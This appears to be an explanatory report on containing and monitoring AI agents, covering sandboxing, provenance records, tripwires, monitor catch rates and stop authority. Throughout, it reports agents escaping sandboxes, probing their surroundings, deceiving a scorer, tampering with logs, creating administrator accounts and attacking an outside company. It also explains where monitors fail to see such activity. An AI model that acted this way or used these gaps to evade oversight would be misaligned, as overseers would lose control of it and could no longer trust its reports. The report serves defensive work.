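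Isolation also hides the agent from the people protecting the computer. Many companies run security software that monitors every employee's machine for suspicious activity, but it can't inspect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears as a single closed program. Administrators can collect Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. Unless the sandbox's maker builds in monitoring, a company may have to choose between tighter isolation and earlier warning of suspicious activity.

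A limit can also make a task impossible, which is dangerous when agents are trained to persist. OpenAI found that models probed their surroundings most often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Stricter network limits can therefore close one route but lead agents to look for others more often. Operators who tighten limits should check that the work is still possible and give the agent a way to report when it isn't.

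The most common drawback of tighter limits is delay. A connection that waits two minutes for approval is a small nuisance when someone is at the desk, but at night the connection is refused because no one is there to approve it. On a larger scale, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release while it hardened its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold after that, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

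### The debate over sandboxing

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asked in September 2026 whether sandboxing is enough to contain rogue agents. In discussing the OpenAI incident, he criticizes the company's security team, which he says rebuilt the package service in July without fixing a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks. He also notes that agents kept getting out after the incident. The dispute is partly about whether the team's carelessness or the agents' persistence matters more.

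#### Build stronger isolation

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames carelessness. Horatau writes that a security engineer would see the incident as a major operational failure, not a breakthrough in AI ability. OpenAI gave isolated agents a shared component with network access, a mistake that security engineers have known about for over 30 years. Browser makers assume that attackers will eventually break their sandboxes, so they add more barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. On this view, OpenAI should have done the same.

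Others want to cut the connection completely. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, security experts told Alspach (2026) that the models best at hacking may need test environments with no outside connection, because ordinary network restrictions had failed to contain them. In 2025, James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed Guillotine, a sandbox for powerful models that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) compares to the containment structures of nuclear power plants. It would have no network connection, isolation enforced by special hardware, and built-in fail-safes.

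The quality of the isolation matters as well as the amount. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which tested whether a standard virtual machine could contain the model GPT-5.6-Cyber. The model escaped often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf machine "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". Even a harmless feature such as a display gives the agent more software to attack. This supports using stripped-down machines like those in Tracekit Box and *SideKernel*, although it doesn't show that they would contain such a model.

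#### Secure the hand-offs that must remain

Much of an agent's indirect influence would remain possible even in a perfect sandbox. If an agent with no network connection writes a fix for the bus company's app, and a programmer copies it out on a memory stick, the fix can still reach customers' phones.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and other institutions, argues that a sandbox controls whether an agent can get at information, but not how the agent uses it afterwards. The researchers examined 11 real attacks on agents and matched each to the security principles it broke. Excessive permissions contributed to at least six. All 11 involved information flowing somewhere it shouldn't have, such as private data reaching an outside server or a stranger's text entering an assistant's memory. Narrower permissions would have helped with many of these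 attacks, but the researchers also want systems to label sensitive information and track where it goes.

The researchers admit that both remedies are harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent gets its task in everyday language, and the task can change as it works. A person or program has to translate "sort out my travel" into exact rules about which sites the agent may use and how much it may spend. If the translation is wrong, a system can enforce the rules perfectly and still allow harm. The researchers call checking that translation an open problem. Tracking information is also hard, because a language model mixes everything it reads and a given sentence can't easily be traced to its source.

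#### Train better-behaved models

METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators at OpenAI, thinks that securing test environments isn't enough. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls it a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months and, with the same motives, will try their hardest to find the remaining holes. She wants companies and governments to develop minimum standards that apply to everyone and a science of training models that aren't motivated to cheat. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the incident, which showed that isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

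Anthropic has tried to measure how much a model's behaviour matters when the sandbox is weak. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something outside that would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Simple measures cut how often they reached outside by up to 96%, which at best would turn one case in three into about one in 75.

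These measures included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, and giving it tools to see and report weaknesses. In Cowork's original design, by contrast, Claude was unaware it was in a sandbox. The results suggest that many excursions happen because the model hasn't been told where the boundary is, rather than because it is determined to cross it. But *Siren* tests whether a model goes through an open gap, not whether it writes something harmful into a file it is supposed to write.

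Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree with security engineers that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They expect companies to achieve more by spending extra money on controlling agents than on improving models' motives. But they don't regard control as a solved problem. They want more research, usable tools and changes in how companies are run, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They concede that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

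Their order of priorities fits the evidence on unnecessary hand-offs. OpenAI removed the package service from its high-risk sandboxes, so even a more capable agent can't exploit it there. Cotra's warning applies more strongly to hand-offs that have to stay. Someone who reviews an agent's code this year may have to review more code next year, written by a model that is better at making a harmful change look ordinary. Restricting the agent's network access doesn't make that review easier.

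## How can defenders detect indirect influence?

Defenders can detect indirect influence by connecting what an agent wrote with what a trusted component later did because of it. Neither event looks suspicious alone. In the office example, one log shows that the agent wrote "Friday's meetings are cancelled" in its notes, which its sandbox permits. Another shows that the nightly program cleared Friday in forty calendars, which is the program's job. To find the problem, a defender has to link the two entries and discover that nobody had cancelled the meetings.

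A monitor that watches only the agent can see what the agent writes. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a monitor secures only one link of a chain, because other components act on the agent's output. Security software on the office's computers can see what those components do, but it looks for intruders, and an authorised program doing its usual work doesn't resemble one. A note or setting can also take effect days after the agent has finished, when nobody is watching that agent any more.

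### The record of a hand-off

A defender needs to know what the agent wrote, which component took it up and what that component then did. It also helps to know what the agent had read beforehand. For the cancelled meetings, a full record might look like this:

| Question | Entry | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| What had the agent read? | An invitation from outside the company | The software around the agent |
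| What did the agent write? | "Friday's meetings are cancelled", at 16:02 | The sandbox |
| Which component took it up? | The nightly program, at 01:00 | The nightly program |
| What did the component do? | Cleared Friday in forty calendars | The calendar service |

These entries come from four places, so the office needs a way to link them. The sandbox could store a fingerprint of the note, like the ones that identify reviewed plugins, and the nightly program could store a fingerprint of whatever it reads. If the fingerprints match, the program acted on exactly what the agent wrote. Matching timestamps would be weaker evidence, because someone else might have edited the notes that evening.

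Hand-offs on a programmer's computer are the hardest to record. Cohen and colleagues note that a program with more authority can pick up a new file there within microseconds, without any network traffic for a monitor to detect.

Pillar sells software that links the file an agent wrote to the program that read it and anything that program then ran. According to Cohen and colleagues, all seven of their findings produce this sequence, so the software doesn't need a list of dangerous files. The claim is most convincing for the flaws in which an editor ran a file the agent had written. In the Docker case, the agent only had to send a request to a service, which a record of files alone could miss.

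### Provenance and identity

Provenance is a record of who or what created a file, message or change. Cohen and colleagues recommend distinguishing files that came from the user, from a downloaded project and from an agent, and advise buyers to ask whether a coding product can do this. An editor that keeps such a record can apply the user's own settings as usual but ask the user before applying settings the agent added later.

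It is easy to lose track of where text came from. If an employee copies the agent's note into an email, the email carries the employee's name. Anthropic describes a similar problem in groups of agents, where one agent reads untrusted pages and passes the facts to another. This can protect the second agent from hidden instructions. But the second agent may trust the summary more than it would trust the page, even though the content comes from the same untrusted source.

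Defenders could label every copy and summary with its original source, an approach similar to Biba's low-water mark policy. But in a company where agents help with most documents, most documents would soon carry the agent label, and it would no longer help defenders decide where to look. The label would stay useful for longer if it also recorded what the agent had read.

Defenders also need logs that identify the agent. If the charity's agent sends email through a staff member's login, the mail service records that person as the sender. If the agent has its own login, defenders can search for its entries.

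OpenAI's package service had no such separation. The company had wanted its network controls to make models' actions traceable, but many sandboxes shared one credential for the service. The credential could show that an agent had left a file, but not which agent. Outside investigators later had to search transcripts to identify who had sent messages. In a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic retired some shared services and started requiring its internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating.

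### Tripwires

A tripwire is something that no legitimate task should touch, so any contact with it deserves attention. The distinctive text that Anthropic's security team added to its chat thread was a tripwire. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems, along with automated programs that regularly test whether its other controls still work.

The charity could add an invented donor to its records, with an email address it gives to nobody. If a message from a stranger arrived at that address, the charity would know that its donor list had leaked, even if every entry in its logs looked authorised.

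Tripwires produce few false alarms because legitimate work rarely touches them. But they often reveal a loss only after it has happened, and most harmful hand-offs never involve a tripwire, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Monitoring changes to code

A monitor can examine a proposed code change before anyone accepts it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a Claude model that checks proposed changes for common errors, obvious security weaknesses, and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects.

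Searching for mismatches is especially useful against indirect influence. If the bus company's agent describes a change as a timetable correction, but the change also alters the release instructions, the reviewer can object even if nobody predicted that problem. A monitor that saw only that the agent had submitted a change would not flag it, because the agent is allowed to submit changes.

Anthropic also runs automatic tests of fixed security rules. For example, if two machines should never be able to exchange traffic, a test checks that they still can't after a change. These tests catch mistakes as well as sabotage, because they check only the result of the change.

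Both measures mainly cover the code that runs Anthropic's infrastructure, so a flawed experiment may never come before this reviewer.

### How well do monitors work?

A monitor can block an action before it happens, review a transcript afterwards, or watch the surrounding computers and network. Only blocking can prevent the first harmful effect, but the monitor has to decide quickly, and each false alarm interrupts someone's work. A transcript reviewer can consider the whole task, although a trusted component may already have acted. Monitoring the computers and network doesn't require understanding the agent's reasoning, but it may detect nothing until the agent has reached something it shouldn't.

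The published results come from very different kinds of test:

| Monitor | When it acts | Result | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Before an action | Catches roughly 83% of overeager actions | Anthropic's own figure |
| Claude Code's auto mode, July 2026 | Before an action | None of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded | Commissioned from an outside company |
| OpenAI's auto-review | Before an action | Would have flagged most dangerous actions in each tested run | After the fact, on runs from the Hugging Face incident |
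| OpenAI's reasoning monitor | During a run | Would have alerted staff over a day before the break-in | After the fact, on the same incident |
| Anthropic's transcript supervisor | After an action | Caught 91–100% of harmful examples | Four small sets of prepared examples |

#### Blocking an action

Auto mode lets Claude Code work with fewer approval requests by having software judge its actions. The software tries to catch overeager actions, which go beyond what the user asked for, such as deleting files the agent was only supposed to sort. At a catch rate of 83%, about one in six overeager actions still goes ahead. Anthropic accepts that any defence based on probabilities will miss some cases, so it combines auto mode with fixed limits.

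The 83% figure doesn't show how many harmful hand-offs auto mode would catch. An agent that writes a false note in the office's folder is doing what the user asked, in a place where it is allowed to write. The note does harm only when the nightly program reads it, and a monitor that checks the agent's actions may have no information about that program.

The later test measured resistance to planted instructions. Willison reports that Trajectory Labs, a company, made 720 attempts against three Claude models running in auto mode, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none succeeded. Willison would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would have produced no successes about 6% of the time (0.996⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.056). Repeated attempts at 72 scenarios provide less evidence than independent attempts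 would, because a model is likely to respond similarly each time it sees the same scenario.

#### OpenAI's tests after the fact

OpenAI tested three of its existing or new safeguards on the Hugging Face incident after it was over.

The filters that look for dangerous hacking in its public products would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. But ExploitGym asks agents to write attacks, so this is weak evidence that the filters would have identified the incident. If a filter flags both the assigned work and the break-in, responders can't use it to determine which agents have gone beyond their task.

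The auto-review system uses another model to review an agent's requests for extra permissions, then blocks the action or asks the user whether to allow it. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. Blocking even a few actions might have disrupted an attack that needed many steps, though persistent agents could also have tried something else.

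OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Before the incident, this monitoring mostly covered agents that wrote code for staff, and much less of the company's research. The agents wrote openly about trying to deceive the scorer, so their reasoning contained plenty of evidence for a monitor to detect.

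All three results benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI knew what had happened and says it had improved its ability to find that kind of behaviour. Tests on known bad runs also don't measure how many false alarms the monitor would raise on ordinary days. An earlier alert might not have changed the outcome, since responders had already received an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue.

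#### Reviewing transcripts

In February, Anthropic used a Claude model to supervise its employees' use of Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor checked at least 10% of code edits and commands. Each check also covered the earlier actions in the same task, so total coverage was higher. The supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and another tool summarised the remaining flags. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

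Anthropic tested the supervisor on four sets of harmful examples. It caught 91% of 187 artificial cases, all of 37 simple cases from the UK AI Security Institute, 98% of 46 cases from another group, and all of five real transcripts that staff had edited to include harmful actions. These are good results, but most of the examples were artificial, and the set of edited real transcripts was very small.

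The catch rates also measure only the first stage. Anthropic had not tested the model that removed false alarms. If it wrongly discarded a fifth of the genuine flags, a 91% catch rate would fall to about 73% (0.91 × 0.8). The supervisor found no action in real use that would have contributed significantly to serious sabotage, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the whole process works.

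According to ai.rud.is (2026), by August Anthropic was running two monitors that reviewed its internal traffic after the fact. One checked every extended-reasoning response from the company's common agent software. It checked each response separately, which would make a harmful sequence of permitted steps harder to recognise.

The UK AI Security Institute treats the counts from its transcript monitor as minimums. Researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on cases that people had found by hand. This check is sensible, but it can't reveal kinds of cheating that both the people and the monitor missed.

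#### What Anthropic's incidents revealed

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's agents didn't help with the incidents it disclosed in July, because those happened in an outside partner's tests. Anthropic says its monitoring had gaps in its coverage of evaluations, especially those run by others. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

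Anthropic has since built a monitor for its own tests that looks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to monitor their tests continuously and to give the monitor the rules of the exercise. Without those rules, a monitor might not distinguish a permitted attack on a practice target from an attack on a real company.

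Anthropic also argues that the safeguards in its public products would have added a layer of defence that these tests lacked. This is a reasonable argument about how the safeguards work, but it doesn't show how often they would have stopped the models.

#### Watching the infrastructure

Monitors outside the agent can catch behavior that nobody thought to look for in a transcript. In one test at the UK AI Security Institute, a configuration mistake made a hacking task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside online service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert, and the attempt caused no damage or leak.

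The alert worked because the outside service's request would have been unwelcome from any source. A request from a service that the institute trusted might have looked like ordinary traffic. Infrastructure monitoring therefore works best when each component has a narrow job, so that anything else it does stands out. OpenAI now checks even approved connections for unusual volume and signs of intrusion or data theft.

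### The arithmetic of false alarms

Harmful hand-offs are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the programs at a large company read files and messages a million times a day, and ten of these are harmful hand-offs from agents. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones each day.

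If *N* is the number of hand-offs, *H* the number of harmful ones, *r* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are genuine is

*rH* ÷ (*rH* + *f*(*N* − *H*))

Here that is 9 ÷ 1,009, or about 0.9%. If each alert takes five minutes to check, a day's alerts take 84 hours, more than ten people can do in an eight-hour day.

Now suppose provenance records show that agents wrote only 10,000 of the million items, including all ten harmful ones. If the same monitor checks only those 10,000, it still raises nine true alerts but only about ten false ones. Nearly half of its 19 alerts are genuine, and one person can check them all in about an hour and a half. The company would need a monitor with a false-alarm rate 100 times lower to achieve this without provenance records.

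| | All items | Items that agents wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful hand-offs caught | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are genuine | 0.9% | 47% |

The improvement depends on complete provenance records. If employees had copied three of the ten harmful items by hand without the agent label, the monitor would check only the other seven and catch about six. Staff would still receive a manageable number of alerts and might not notice that anything was missing.

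False alarms also affect how people treat real warnings. Anthropic began tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings about flawed training tasks after its reviewers wrongly dismissed some.

### Activity that monitors can't see

Isolation can hide an agent from security software, as it did in Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic advises other developers to discuss this with customers' security teams early.

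Ghosh accepts a similar limit in Tracekit Box. It records every connection and file that crosses the boundary of its virtual machine, but not the individual programs the agent starts inside. This is a fair compromise for detecting indirect influence, since a hand-off has to cross the boundary. However, without a record of those programs, it is harder to work out afterwards why the agent produced a particular file.

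A configuration mistake can remove records without anyone noticing. The Next Web reported that a single setting at Anthropic had switched off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the record of flagged requests on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges. Staff could later find the flagged ones only by going back to the raw transcripts. A company can reduce this risk by using separate settings for blocking and logging, and by regularly sending a harmless test case that should appear in the log.

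Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on that reasoning staying honest and readable. In spring 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally let some training runs reward or penalise the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because doing so could teach a model to hide its real thinking. It also modified its new monitor before using it in training, so that the model wouldn't learn to evade the monitor. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

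### Can an agent alter the record?

A record is reliable only if the agent can't change it. Greenblatt (2026), an outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident, lists log tampering among the ways the agents tried to fool the scorer.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the final logs that its scorers and monitors receive. This seems to conflict with the tampering that Wijk and colleagues found in about 7% of their transcripts. Both accounts could be correct if OpenAI's monitors read a different copy of the logs from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI's statement also covers only the attempts it noticed.

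Anyone reconstructing an incident has to check the transcripts against records the agents couldn't reach, such as logs from network equipment or an outside service.

In Tracekit Box, the signer, which is the outside program that records each decision, links its entries in a chain, so that each fingerprint depends on the one before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint and *H* is the function that calculates fingerprints. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. The system stops the agent if it can't save a required entry.

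A person who controls the signer could still rebuild the whole chain. For stronger protection, Ghosh recommends running the signer under its own user account and having a witness on another computer. Even then, the record covers only events that reached the signer.

### Who may stop a run?

An alert prevents harm only if a person or program has the authority to act on it. OpenAI has connected its reasoning monitors to a system designed to notify security and research staff of concerning activity, with a target of 30 minutes from detection. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, go at any hour to on-call staff, who may end the experiment.

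If the teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff no longer need to prove that a run is dangerous before stopping it. Such a rule would have called for a pause on 27 June.

If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes between detection and the pause. A pause at that point might have limited the attack on Hugging Face, which took hours to spread beyond the first server. The same delay is too long for a hand-off that takes effect in seconds, so defenders still need to block irreversible actions in advance.

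The rule also depends on staff responding. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff on call don't respond, and on tools that can stop every run of a particular task or type of agent at once. It also plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outside organisations and approve a restart. Anthropic's new monitor ends a task before a person reviews it. This is faster, but each false alarm ends a run unnecessarily, which is easier to accept in a test than when an agent is partway through a customer's work.

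Anthropic expected its investigations to catch blatant misbehaviour, but in February it had not measured how well they worked and thought they might miss subtler cases. A record of hand-offs would help investigators after a run stops because it lists the components they need to check.

Stopping the agent also does not undo its changes. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Anything the responders missed could have been as useful to later agents as the keys left in the package service. In the office example, staff would have to restore the forty calendars and delete the false note before the nightly program read it again.
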